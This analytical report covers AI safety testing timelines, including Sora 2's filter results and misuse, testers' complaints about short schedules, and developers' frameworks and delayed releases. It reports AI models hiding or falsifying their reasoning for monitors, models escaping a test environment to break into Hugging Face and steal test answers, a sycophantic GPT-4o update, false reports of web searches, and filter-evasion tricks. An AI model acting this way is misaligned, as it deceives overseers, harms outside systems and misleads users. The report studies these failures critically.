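Testers measure a filter's errors by giving it both forbidden and permitted material. OpenAI tested its classifier for detecting children on 4,974 pictures. It flagged 1,555 of the 1,589 pictures of realistic children, a recall of 97.9%. It also flagged 366 other pictures, so its precision (the share of flagged pictures that showed realistic children) was 81%. Most of the false alarms were cartoons or other fictional children.

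OpenAI tested the nudity filters on a much smaller set of about 200 forbidden examples. The filters stopped 97.25% of them at the request stage and 97.59% by the end, so the checks on finished clips caught almost nothing the first filter had missed. About five examples got through, but with a sample this small, the true failure rate could plausibly be from 1% to 6%.

Fixed sets of requests also miss attacks that take several steps. Red-teamers testing the first version of Sora picked the most worrying clip they could get, uploaded it again, and used the editing tools to push it further towards forbidden content. They also found that medical and science-fiction settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content, and OpenAI added protections in response.

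### The launch of Sora 2

OpenAI released Sora 2 on 30 September 2025, along with an iPhone app for making clips and sharing them in a public feed. A feature called cameo let users put themselves in videos and decide who else could use their likeness. OpenAI published the *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) the same day.

OpenAI described its tests of the first Sora, which it announced in February 2024 and released that December, in much more detail than its tests of Sora 2. More than 300 artists and other early users of the first Sora made over 500,000 requests in nine months. Red-teamers in nine countries worked from September into December and tested more than 15,000 generations. For Sora 2, OpenAI said that members of its Red Team Network had tested the model and its safeguards, but it did not say how many members took part or how long they had. *OpenAI's new Sora video generator to require copyright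 holders to opt out* (Babu, 2025) cites a Wired report that OpenAI's own staff got the app the week before the launch. Testing of the model itself may have begun much earlier.

To test the filters, OpenAI ran thousands of adversarial prompts from red-teaming through a helpful-only version of Sora 2. The company then measured how many of the unsafe clips the filters blocked and how many harmless ones they let through.

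| Type of content | Unsafe clips blocked | Harmless clips allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Sexual, without a real person's likeness | 96.0% | 96.2% |
| Sexual, with a real person's likeness | 98.4% | 97.6% |
| Self-harm | 99.7% | 94.6% |
| Violence and gore | 95.1% | 97.0% |
| Forbidden political persuasion | 95.5% | 98.7% |
| Extremism and hate | 96.8% | 99.1% |

About one in twenty violent clips in the test got past the filters, and a real user can try again. If a user tried ten different wordings with independent chances of success, at least one would get through about 40% of the time. For sexual clips with a real person's likeness, ten tries would produce at least one success 15% of the time.

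OpenAI could make the filters stricter, but they would block more harmless clips. Suppose users make a million requests, 10,000 of them for forbidden sexual content without a real person's likeness. At the rates in the table, the filters would miss about 400 forbidden clips and block about 38,000 harmless ones. The figure of 38,000 is probably too high, because ordinary requests should be easier to judge than test cases taken from red-teaming.

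The table has no row for copyrighted characters, non-sexual impersonation, or false news other than political persuasion. These were three of the main dangers of a realistic video generator, and all three caused problems within weeks.

OpenAI held back some features of the Sora app at launch. Users couldn't edit existing videos or upload photorealistic pictures of people, and filters were meant to block public figures who had not given consent. In *Launching Sora responsibly* (2025), the company also promised watermarks, stronger protection for teenagers, and filters against music that imitates living artists. Access was by invitation, but the app still had a million downloads in five days.

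### What went wrong in the first weeks

In the week before it launched Sora 2, OpenAI began telling studios and talent agencies that the app could use their copyrighted characters unless they opted out, Babu reported, citing the Wall Street Journal. Mark Lemley, a law professor at Stanford, said OpenAI was exposing itself to lawsuits, according to The Economic Times' *OpenAI launches Sora 2, an AI video app to rival TikTok* (2025).

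*OpenAI wasn't expecting Sora's copyright drama* (Field, 2025) reports that users soon filled the app with well-known cartoon characters, including a Nazi SpongeBob and a criminal Pikachu. On 3 October, three days after the launch, Sam Altman announced that rights holders would get more control, under a system closer to the opt-in rule for people's faces. He also proposed sharing revenue with them. Cartoon Brew, an animation news site, reprinted his post in full.

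The ban on public figures did not cover people who had died. Users made videos of Martin Luther King Jr. that his daughter Bernice King called demeaning, Fortune (2025) reported. On 17 October, OpenAI and King's estate announced that Sora would temporarily stop depicting him. OpenAI cited a "strong free speech" interest in showing historical figures but let other estates request the same treatment, according to Engadget's *OpenAI suspends Sora depictions of Martin Luther King Jr* (2025).

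NewsGuard, a company that tracks misinformation, had two analysts ask Sora for videos of 20 false claims then circulating online, rewording a refused request up to twice. *OpenAI's Sora* (Rubinson and Chomnalez, 2025) reports that Sora produced videos of 16 claims, 11 of them on the first attempt. The 16 included all five claims from Russian influence operations, one of which was about a Moldovan official destroying ballots. With only 20 claims, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%. The analysts had also excluded claims centred on named officials.

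This result is compatible with OpenAI's 95.5% block rate for political persuasion, because a filter can block most content of every type its developer measured and still let through most of the false news. Several of NewsGuard's claims, such as one about an airline removing a passenger for wearing a political hat, fit none of the content types in OpenAI's table.

The safeguards for public figures were also inconsistent. Sora refused requests that named Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, but on 10 October it made videos of a man resembling him when the analysts asked for "Ukraine's wartime chief". The same wording failed on 15 and 16 October. OpenAI may have fixed the filter, or results may vary between attempts.

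NewsGuard removed Sora's watermark in about four minutes with a free online tool. Three fabricated videos of police detaining and pepper-spraying protesters drew millions of views and convinced many people, even though they still carried the watermark. In a later NewsGuard test, ChatGPT failed to recognise 92.5% of Sora videos as artificial and Google's Gemini missed 78%, according to The Decoder. OpenAI had tools for tracing clips back to Sora but kept them for internal use.

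According to RMIT's *The Repost #07* (2025), researchers also told the Guardian that they could make videos of mass shootings and bomb scares, and users shared prompts that got around the limits on sexual content. Neither report shows how often the filters failed.

### Failures that longer testing could have caught

Longer testing would have done little to keep copyrighted characters out of Sora's videos. OpenAI already knew in September that Sora could generate characters such as SpongeBob, and had chosen to allow it. The King videos also followed from a product choice. *Forgiveness Before Permission*, an article from the University of Miami's law review, explains that OpenAI's rules permitted depictions of dead celebrities. More red-teaming might have shown how unpleasant such videos could become, but OpenAI would still have had to change the rule to prevent them.

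OpenAI needed a different test for false news more than a longer one. Two outsiders found the problem in a day with 20 requests, and each clip usually took less than five minutes to make. OpenAI could have run the same requests before launch, but deciding what to block would have been harder, because a filter can't easily determine whether the claim in an invented news broadcast is false or whether the user intends it as satire.

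Extra testing time would have helped most with finding prompts that get past a filter. Describing a person instead of naming them, as with Zelensky, is a standard trick, and an experienced team would probably have found more examples in another few weeks. But it could not have found as many as a million people trying prompts and telling one another what worked, so OpenAI needed to be able to fix the filters quickly after launch, however long it tested.

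Watching the generated videos takes up much of the testing time. The 15,000 generations that red-teamers tested for the first Sora would last about 42 hours if each were ten seconds long, not counting time spent replaying clips or discussing difficult cases. Software can do some of this work, but it may miss the same content as the filters being tested.

### Whether rules for likeness and copyright need real use

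Altman defended the copyright reversal as a lesson OpenAI could learn only from a released product. He said the company had discussed the question at length beforehand but could now "do more than just theorize". Some rights holders wanted users to play with their characters and others wanted a complete ban, and he expected the best arrangement to emerge through trial and error. He had also written in his launch post, *Sora 2*, that he could imagine people using the app for bullying and that OpenAI would discover new problems if it became popular.

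YouTube offers some precedent for this view. Scientific American's *Marilyn Monroe in Game of Thrones?* compares Sora with early YouTube, which hosted a lot of pirated material before it developed a system for identifying protected works. But YouTube built that system under pressure from a lawsuit, so rights holders may bear losses while a company learns to protect their work.

Critics object that other people were harmed while OpenAI gained the experience. *Forgiveness Before Permission* makes this argument about King's family, who could ask OpenAI to stop only after the videos had spread. Lemley's warning also shows that outsiders could predict the copyright dispute without user data.

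OpenAI could still have learned from real use if it had launched Sora 2 with only the characters whose owners had agreed, then added others as it reached terms with their owners. It had planned a similar start for the first Sora, letting only a small group of users upload pictures of people and monitoring them closely. Starting this way would have revealed less about what people wanted to make with unlicensed characters, and the app might have been less popular. But fewer people would have had to track down videos they had never agreed to. Learning from real use is easier to justify for details such as revenue sharing, which OpenAI could hardly have settled before release, than for the choice between opt-in and opt-out.

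### The end of the Sora app

OpenAI announced on 24 March 2026 that it was closing Sora, less than six months after launching the app. It wanted to concentrate its staff and computing power on fewer products, according to Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026). A spokesperson told Engadget that the research team would keep working on simulating the physical world for robotics (*OpenAI is shutting down its Sora video generation app*, 2026). Safety was not part of either explanation, although AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) noted that the app had caused alarm in Hollywood.

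OpenAI closed the Sora app on 26 April, and software developers were due to lose access on 24 September (*OpenAI Exits Video Generation*). OpenAI also ended a $1 billion deal with Disney. Civil society groups complained that people harmed by Sora videos still had no redress (Field, 2026, *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*). Closing a generator does not remove videos that people have already downloaded and posted elsewhere.

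Sora may return under another owner. In October, OpenAI was negotiating with a start-up for film-makers whose founders include Bill Peebles, the former head of Sora research, and the Hollywood executive Jeffrey Katzenberg. The start-up could customise the model heavily under the deal, but they had not agreed on whether it would receive the trained parameters, according to 智东西's *OpenAI弃子变棋子，Sora借初创公司复活* (2026), a Chinese summary of a report by The Information. If the start-up received them, it would have to build and test its own safeguards, because most of Sora's protections ran on OpenAI's systems.

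### Google, ByteDance and xAI

The Information's *OpenAI's Plan To Revive Sora* noted that Google and xAI kept working on video generation after OpenAI left. Google, known in video for Veo, introduced a new line, Gemini Omni, in May 2026. Google DeepMind's *Gemini Omni Flash Model Card* (2026) lists automated tests, human and automated red-teaming, and a review before release. It contains no safety results, so readers can't compare the model's filters with Sora 2's or judge whether Google found any serious problems.

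Google's Omni Flash can change what a person says in an existing video, which would make it easy to fake a politician's statements. Google withheld this feature at launch while it studied how to release it safely, and set no date for doing so. OpenAI did not take a similar precaution with copyrighted characters before its launch. Google also marks Omni Flash's videos with SynthID, an invisible watermark.

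ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, restricted its video generator Seedance 2.0 after complaints had begun. In February 2026, realistic AI videos of Chinese celebrities were spreading on short-video platforms, and the agent of the actor and director Stephen Chow questioned why the platforms allowed it. Seedance 2.0 drew criticism for its ability to imitate real people, and ByteDance had paused that feature by 11 February, according to headlines on the technology site DoNews. The pause came after some people's faces had already been copied, but before ByteDance added Seedance 2.0 to Doubao, its AI assistant, on 12 February.

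xAI deliberately allowed more. It launched Grok Imagine, an image and video generator, in August 2025 with a "spicy" setting for sexual content, which soon made topless videos of Taylor Swift for a journalist who hadn't asked for nudity. Around the new year, users of the social network X had Grok turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised pictures. In January 2026, X first limited image generation there to paying users and then said it would block edits that put real people in revealing clothing. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and Britain's communications regulator and the European Commission opened investigations. Most of the January cases involved still images, but a video generator that starts from a photograph can do the same harm. xAI hardly needed a longer test to learn that people would point a tool for sexual content at real women.

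### The leading models of autumn 2026

Developers of video generators have also adopted a fast release schedule. Google released Omni Flash on 19 May, version 1.1 on 27 August (100 days later) and version 1.2 on 5 November (70 days later). Among Chinese rivals, Vidu Q4 Preview became available on 8 October and Kling 4.0 on 15 October, and Omni 1.2 Flash then took first place in two public rankings, according to a November comparison on DoNews.

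The announcements were mainly about quality, control and cost. *Gemini Omni 1.1 Flash lets you build with more control* (Nangia and Fortin, 2026) presented new creative tools for developers. *Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Nangia, 2026) advertised 15-second clips, better consistency and a 30% lower price. The DoNews comparison tested Seedance 2.5, Kling 4.0, Vidu Q4 Preview and Wan 3.0 on instruction following, fidelity to reference pictures, speed and how often users had to retry, but gave no information about their safeguards.

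Some new features make old safety tests less useful. *Google announces Gemini Omni 1.2 Flash* (Oberoi, 2026) reported that version 1.2 of Omni Flash has more natural speech and lets users edit a clip over several turns. Better speech makes impersonation more convincing, and editing over several turns makes it easier for attackers to repeat the step-by-step method that worked on the first Sora. A developer that only reran its single-request tests on the new version could miss both risks.

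By November, at least one of the three best video models had open weights, according to gen-ai.news' *Best AI Video Generation Models in 2026* (2026). People who download an open-weight video model can run it without the developer's filters, as they can with coding models, and also without its consent checks or visible watermark. The developer can't fix copies already downloaded, so testing before release matters more for open models than for Sora, where OpenAI could change a rule in days.

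OpenAI has since changed how it measures the safeguards of its image generator. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, released in September 2026, it said it had moved from checking outputs against a list of forbidden types towards measuring the real risk of harmful output, based on what it had seen in the released product. A similar approach to video might have revealed the gap between Sora 2's high block rates and NewsGuard's results.

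### Safety frameworks and laws

The safety frameworks that govern frontier language models barely apply to video. When OpenAI assessed the first Sora under its 2023 framework, it found no evidence of significant risk in cybersecurity, autonomy, or chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, because a video generator doesn't operate computers or supply scientific knowledge. In the framework's remaining category, persuasion, OpenAI saw a possible risk from impersonation and false information, and cited its filters and watermarks as the remedy.

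OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks tracked under its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, five months before it released Sora 2. The Sora 2 card contains no assessment under the framework. Google's framework still covers harmful manipulation, but on that risk the Omni Flash card only links to the safety report for Gemini 3 Pro, a model that writes text. Neither company has published a level of realism or ease of impersonation at which it would delay a video model.

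Laws on catastrophic risk also leave out many of the harms video generators can cause. California's SB 53 concerns events that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage, and only when they happen in certain ways, such as through help with weapons or a cyberattack. A sexual deepfake or a fake news clip would not normally qualify. The EU's Code of Practice lists harmful manipulation as a systemic risk, so it could in principle cover a very capable general model that also makes video, but its safety chapter does not apply to smaller, specialised generators. People harmed by these products have so far had to rely mainly on copyright, privacy and online safety law, which apply regardless of how long the developer tested the product.

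## What testers say about the pace, and how developers answer

Developers publish few dates for their internal tests. Most of what outsiders know about those tests comes from people who talked to reporters, usually anonymously.

### One week for GPT-4o

In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had fitted its tests of GPT-4o for catastrophic risks into a single week. Three people familiar with the matter said that some members of the safety team had felt pressured to rush the tests to meet a May launch date. The three asked for anonymity because they feared retaliation. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the tests began. Many employees expected the model to pass but were dismayed at how the company treated its new safety framework, which it was applying to a major model for the first time.

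A representative of the team that ran the tests, also anonymous, confirmed that they took a week. He said this was long enough to finish them but acknowledged that the timing was "squeezed". He had foreseen the problem in April and agreed on a fallback with company leaders. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested. The team rehearsed for a few weeks and booked human evaluators in several cities, which cost hundreds of thousands of dollars. It also warned the Safety Advisory Group that the group would have little time to study the results. OpenAI's spokesperson, Lindsey Held, denied that the company had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

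OpenAI's published dates suggest a more relaxed pace, because outside red-teamers had worked on GPT-4o since early March. Both accounts can be true. The red-teamers attacked successive early versions, while the staff who checked for catastrophic risks had to wait for the model they would assess.

### The Financial Times report of April 2025

On 11 April 2025, the Financial Times reported, citing eight sources, that OpenAI was giving testers "just days" for evaluations that had once taken months. *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025) describes the sources as people familiar with the matter, while TechBriefly's *OpenAI speeds AI testing, sparks safety concerns* (2025) identifies them as OpenAI staff or outside testers.

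One person involved in testing OpenAI's o3 shortly before its release called the schedule "reckless". "We had more thorough safety testing when [the technology] was less important," the same person said, according to Windows Central's *OpenAI is reportedly prioritizing shiny products over safety processes (again)*. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push* quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, as saying that no law required companies to tell the public what their models could do and that "they're all in a rush".

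GPT-4 had about six months of testing before its release in 2023, and a person familiar with that work said testers found some of the model's dangerous abilities only after two months. A shorter test might have missed them, and METR had just three weeks with GPT-5. But testers in 2022 had few ready-made tests for such a model, so testers today would probably find the same abilities faster. The accounts also leave out what these abilities were and how long anyone had been looking for them.

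The Financial Times also complained about tests OpenAI had promised, in which it would give a model extra training to bring out abilities such as helping to make biological weapons. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* notes that the safety report for o3-mini mentioned such a test of GPT-4o but gave no results for newer models. Outsiders can check this omission in the published report, so it is stronger evidence than a source's impression that the work had become less thorough.

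### Complaints from testers and staff in 2026

In July 2026, some outside testers told Axios that they were getting far less time than before, in some cases days instead of weeks. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* does not say how many testers said this. The testers also said they shared a single, limited connection to a model with other testers, so they quickly used up their allowance. If four groups share such a connection equally for five days, each can do only as much as one group could do alone in a day and a quarter.

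Lawrence Chan, who used to work at METR, linked these problems to developers' control over access. Because companies choose whether to let outsiders test their private models, he said, "you have to stay on their good side". An evaluator that complains in public risks losing access to the next model, so former employees may speak more freely than current ones.

*OpenAI is begging for someone to slow the AI race* (Curi, Mills and Fried, 2026) reports public statements by three insiders in September. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, said he was leaving because neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon's warning about the danger but thought Anthropic was trying its best. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, wrote that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep scaling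 at full speed for much longer.

*AI employees sound alarm* (Mills, 2026) draws on the largest group of sources, more than two dozen people familiar with debates at Anthropic and OpenAI. They described growing doubts about the companies' unreleased models. Many employees no longer believed these models could be released safely. Some wanted to keep them for internal use, and others wanted the companies to stop training new ones. Sources said the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

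More testing time would not necessarily resolve these doubts. The GPT-4o testers had established tests but too little time to run them, whereas the November sources said that researchers had not found a way to control the most advanced models. OpenAI told Mills that it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back even to its own disadvantage, but added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe."

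### How much the testimony can prove

None of these reports shows what share of testers was unhappy. People who think their schedule is reasonable have little reason to call a reporter, and the same person may have spoken to more than one outlet. Outside evaluators also stand to gain from longer tests, which bring them more access and perhaps more paid work. On the other hand, fear of retaliation discourages testers from complaining. In June 2024, several current and former OpenAI employees asked AI companies to let staff warn the public despite confidentiality agreements.

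Published testing windows confirm that some outside testers had only days. Apollo Research, for example, had only days with GPT-6 Astra, less than two months after testers complained to Axios. But METR had at least 15 days with o3, the main model in the Financial Times report. The testers' accounts are therefore much better evidence that some testers were rushed than that testers in general have less time than they used to.

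The most convincing criticism of GPT-4o's schedule comes from OpenAI's own representative, who had good reason to defend it but said, "This (was) just not the best way to do it."

### Automated tests as a substitute for time

Johannes Heidecke, who led OpenAI's safety systems, told the Financial Times that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. Four days after the newspaper's report, OpenAI published a new version of its Preparedness Framework. *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) said the company had built automated tests that "can keep up with this faster cadence".

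The evidence supports this defence best for coding models, because OpenAI's repeated tests of Codex revealed the jump in GPT-5.3-Codex's ability to attack networks. The defence is weaker for agents, since human red-teamers found faults in dots that automated attacks had missed. It is also weaker for video, since Sora 2 produced false news even though its filters had scored highly.

Automated tests also become less useful as models improve. Amin Karbasi, the chief AI scientist at Cisco, described "a crisis in benchmarking" to Axios. Replacements can be expensive. Someone asked EquiStamp, an evaluation company, to build a harder cybersecurity test that would require models to find serious, unpublished software flaws. Its chief executive, Chris Canal, said he would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each, bidding against the Russian and North Korean governments.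 Twenty would cost $1 million to $2 million. Assembling the test would also take time that automation can't shorten, even if a program might run the finished test overnight.

Testers also have to be able to trust the automated monitors. In September 2026, Pachocki warned that reading a model's written reasoning was becoming a less effective way to check for misbehaviour (Fortune, 2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an AI company, investigators used AI tools to review the agents' records. Alan Chan of GovAI, a think tank, called those tools "super, super unreliable", according to *'We can't trust them completely'* (Gioino, 2026).

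OpenAI's own policies limit what it can conclude from a quick test. In May 2026, OpenAI wrote that its *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a single measurement of a model's ability as a lower bound, because better prompts and tools might bring out more. A lower bound cannot by itself show that a model is below a threshold, so the company adds a safety margin. It has sometimes treated a model as over the threshold when it could not rule that out.

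Such caution can make up for some of the missing time. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity and immediately required more monitoring. By 1 September, after further tests, OpenAI had concluded that the model did meet the threshold, but the added monitoring had not had to wait for that result. This approach fails when a test shows no sign of danger.

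### Early checkpoints and small steps

A former member of OpenAI's technical staff told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test a checkpoint and then release a later version. OpenAI replied that its checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models, according to The Decoder. OpenAI set a stricter aim in the framework it published the same month, writing that its tests of dangerous abilities should approximate what an attacker could get from the "deployment candidate model", the version it intends to release. Anthropic made a similar claim about a checkpoint in September 2026, describing the one it used for much of Mythos 5.1's biological testing as representative.

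Both companies' argument is stronger for tests of scientific knowledge than for tests of safeguards and agents. Safeguards and agents can change in the last days before launch, as ChatGPT agent apparently did while SecureBio was testing it. Developers could support their claim by publishing automated test results for both the checkpoint and the final model.

OpenAI's fallback plan for GPT-4o made better use of an early checkpoint. If the final version had failed, the company would have released the checkpoint its staff had tested, so nobody would have had to assume that the tested and released versions were alike.

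Developers also save time by treating a release as a small step. In the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI predicted that "the majority of deployments need few new safeguards" and little new testing of them, because it could reuse earlier work. GPT-5.2-Codex was a modest update in the ability to attack networks, but GPT-5.3-Codex was not. OpenAI knew this because it had tested both models, so expecting a small step can justify skipping a human trial but not the quick tests that check the expectation. Agents and video generators can also change greatly as products with little or no change in the model, as OpenAI's dots did.

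OpenAI published no system card for GPT-4.1 because it did not consider it a frontier model. If a stronger model has already passed the tests for catastrophic risks, a weaker one probably doesn't need to repeat them all. But a weaker model can still obey hidden instructions or misreport its work, and may do so more often, so OpenAI's argument is a poor reason to skip the system card.

### Experimental launches and learning from real use

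Some developers release a product as a preview and finish the safety work or documentation later, as Google did with Gemini 2.5 Pro. A preview is safer than a full launch only if it limits who can use the product or what the product can do. Anthropic's first pilot of Claude in Chrome limited both. OpenAI initially withheld some of GPT-4o's multimedia features to continue its safety work, as Held told the Washington Post. OpenAI's first stage for dots was open to everyone who paid for ChatGPT, so it did little to reduce the number of people who would encounter a fault.

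Developers have long argued that they also learn things from users that they cannot learn in a laboratory. "You can't build the perfect product in a lab," said Yusuf Mehdi, a Microsoft vice president, in February 2023. NYU Stern's *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes his remark as an example of companies testing products on the public.

OpenAI calls its version of this policy iterative deployment. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) defends it on the broader ground that society needs time to understand and adapt to each new level of ability. A series of small releases gives people more warning than one large release after years of secrecy. Altman traces the policy to GPT-2, an early model that OpenAI worried unnecessarily about releasing. He adds that iterative deployment is not the company's only safety strategy, and he expects periods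 when developers will have to solve serious problems before going further.

GPT-2 is weak evidence for quickly releasing models as capable as Astra. Altman's point about society is also a better argument for releasing models in small steps than for releasing them every few weeks, because people need time to adapt to each step.

Real use reveals problems that laboratory tests miss. For example, OpenAI's simulation greatly underestimated how often GPT-5.4 would falsely report having searched the web. Such mistakes are usually mild and reversible, and developers can fix them after launch. Real use is much less helpful for finding rare attacks, which criminals may conceal even in a widely used product. For biological weapons, waiting to learn from the first successful misuse would defeat the purpose of testing.

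OpenAI argues in its *Frontier Governance Framework* that monitoring after launch deals with many manipulation risks, such as influence operations, better than testing the model beforehand. Monitoring is necessary to see who is running a campaign and how far it spreads. But testers can find out before launch whether a model will produce material for such a campaign, as NewsGuard's analysts showed with 20 requests to Sora.

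Companies have also learned from incidents before any customer was involved. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test. Gioino reported that Anthropic's Claude models hacked three companies during testing, while running without the safety monitoring the company uses on public versions. Alan Chan concluded that the evaluations developers publish before a release may not have represented where the models were actually used. This is also a problem for iterative deployment, because the most dangerous use may already be happening inside the company.

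### What caution achieves when rivals release anyway

Developers say that one company's restraint achieves less if its competitors carry on. In November 2026, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, argued that competition between companies "drives progress, gives people choice, and helps prevent a concentration of power" (OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*). In the same post, they warned that a company holding back alone can lose ground, according to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026). The US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, applied the same argument to countries in September: "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause."

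OpenAI wrote the argument into its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements for that type of danger. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened, and OpenAI sets three further conditions:

- the change must not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm;
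- OpenAI must announce the change publicly;
- its safeguards must remain more protective than the other developer's, and it must share information to support that claim.

Fortune (2025) reported that critics objected to this clause. Its last condition is meant to prevent a race to the bottom, and would partly do so. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 95% of attacks and a rival's stop 60%. OpenAI could lower its own to 61%, but the rival could not then use the same clause to go lower, because OpenAI's safeguards would still be stricter. The least careful company would still set the minimum for everyone else. The condition about overall risk also becomes easier to meet as a rival becomes more reckless, because OpenAI's changes then add less to the total.

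The clause concerns safeguards and does not mention shorter tests. OpenAI may also replace or remove it. In August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026).

Rivals' behaviour matters most when several models offer the same dangerous help. A person who wants to make a known biological weapon can choose the least protected model, so an extra month of testing at one company may do little to stop them. Extra testing helps much more with faults in a particular product. If ChatGPT can leak a customer's email, the same weakness in a competitor's agent does not make that customer any safer. Similarly, the existence of other video generators did not help the family of Martin Luther King Jr. For agents and video products, competition explains why a company wants to launch early but hardly reduces the value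 of testing first.

Waiting has a commercial cost. Extending a test from ten working days to twenty delays a launch by two weeks, and a model's usage falls by half in about six weeks. But a company can survive some delay. OpenAI paused part of its training for two weeks in August, and its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes "great cost and delays to frontier research" from its new security work. The company still released Astra in the same week as new models from Anthropic, Google and Meta.

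Delaying a release can also hurt people who would use the model for good. When the US government asked OpenAI to limit a release in June 2026, the company objected that such a process keeps the best tools from "cyber defenders" and others who need them, according to the University of Georgia's *OpenAI Has New AI Models. Here’s Why You Can’t Use Them*. This is a good reason to give vetted defenders early access, as Anthropic does with Mythos, but a much weaker reason to give everyone else access before the tests are finished.

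By September 2026, OpenAI was citing competition from rivals as an argument for common rules. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026) wrote that confidence in safety must increasingly set the pace, and called for shared standards on when development should slow or stop. Alex Bores, a New York legislator sceptical of such appeals, said that technology companies have a long history of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. Binding rules for all developers would remove much of the competitive disadvantage of testing longer, but OpenAI's November proposal did not specify the first limit or the evidence a company would need to pass it.

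## Releases held back or withdrawn, and moves to test earlier

Developers have sometimes delayed or withdrawn releases despite competition. Since April 2025, OpenAI has withdrawn one update, delayed one flagship model and cancelled another over safety, and the US government has held up models from both OpenAI and Anthropic. These cases come closest to an experiment on testing time, because outsiders can sometimes compare what a developer knew before and after the extra days. But the sample is biased, because developers usually wait when they already suspect a fault, so they probably find more with extra time than they would for an ordinary release.

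### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI gave ChatGPT users a new version of GPT-4o that flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI monitored its use over the weekend and changed the model's instructions late on Sunday. On Monday, 28 April, it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

OpenAI's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), describes fairly normal checks before the launch. Staff ran automated tests and safety tests, and experts spent time using the model. OpenAI then gave the update to a small number of users and compared their reactions with those of people using the old version. The automated results looked good, and the users seemed to like the update. Some experts said the model "felt" slightly off, but they were mostly worried about its tone and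 style. OpenAI's release tests didn't cover sycophancy, although its researchers were already studying related problems, such as emotional reliance. The company trusted the favourable results over the experts' unease and later called this the wrong decision.

A longer user trial might have made the mistake worse. OpenAI had started training the model on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it thought this had weakened the training that limited flattery. People often approve of answers that agree with them, and the trial also measured approval, so another month of it would have made OpenAI more confident in a misleading result. Spending a day writing a test for flattery would have been more useful than extending the trial.

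Afterwards, OpenAI promised that problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality could block a launch, even when the only evidence was the judgement of people who had used the model. It also planned to let some users volunteer to try new versions early.

### The breach of Hugging Face

In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped from a closed test environment, broke into Hugging Face's systems and stole the answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking. One was the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol, and the other was a more capable, unreleased model. Tyler Johnson, founder of the Midas Project, said the attack went on over a weekend without human direction (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has*). According to *OpenAI to limit access to Astra model’s advanced cyber features* (Forlini, 2026), OpenAI did not know about the attack until a week later.

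A longer test in the same environment would only have given the models more chances to escape. OpenAI later concluded that the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the breach. When testers switch those safeguards off, they depend on the test environment being isolated and on someone noticing quickly when that isolation fails.

Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found that its models had also broken into real systems. The earliest case went unnoticed for about five months, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says it has overtaken Anthropic*. The models were doing a hacking exercise as instructed and could not tell that the fictional network included real machines. If each of the three break-ins that Gioino reported involved a single run, the rate was about one in 47,000, and a test of 12,000 runs would have had less than a one-in-four chance of producing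 even one. But Anthropic had already recorded these break-ins without noticing them, so it needed people or software to read the records more than it needed extra runs.

Some outside experts thought the breach should have stopped OpenAI's development work. Under the Preparedness Framework, OpenAI must "halt further development" of a model at the Critical level until it has specified adequate safeguards. Johnson and Nathan Calvin of Encode thought the models appeared to have reached that level. Johnson acknowledged that this was open to dispute, because the definition requires attacks on unknown flaws "of all severity levels". OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about the rating but promised a technical report. It later called Astra the first model it had rated Critical, so it had evidently not given that rating to either model in the breach.

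### What Astra's delay changed

The breach led to four months of pauses, delays and releases at OpenAI:

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| August | Paused some training for two weeks |
| 7 August | Concluded that Astra might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run for future versions of Astra |
| 1 September | Confirmed the Critical rating |
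| 3 September | Began releasing Astra |
| 21 to 27 September | Paused training of its most advanced models again |
| 28 September | Announced that it would not release GPT-6.1 Astra |
| 17 November | Released GPT-6.2 Astra |

According to Forlini, an OpenAI spokesperson told reporters that Astra was late by "a certain number of weeks", first because of the pause and then because OpenAI took more time to make the launch safe.

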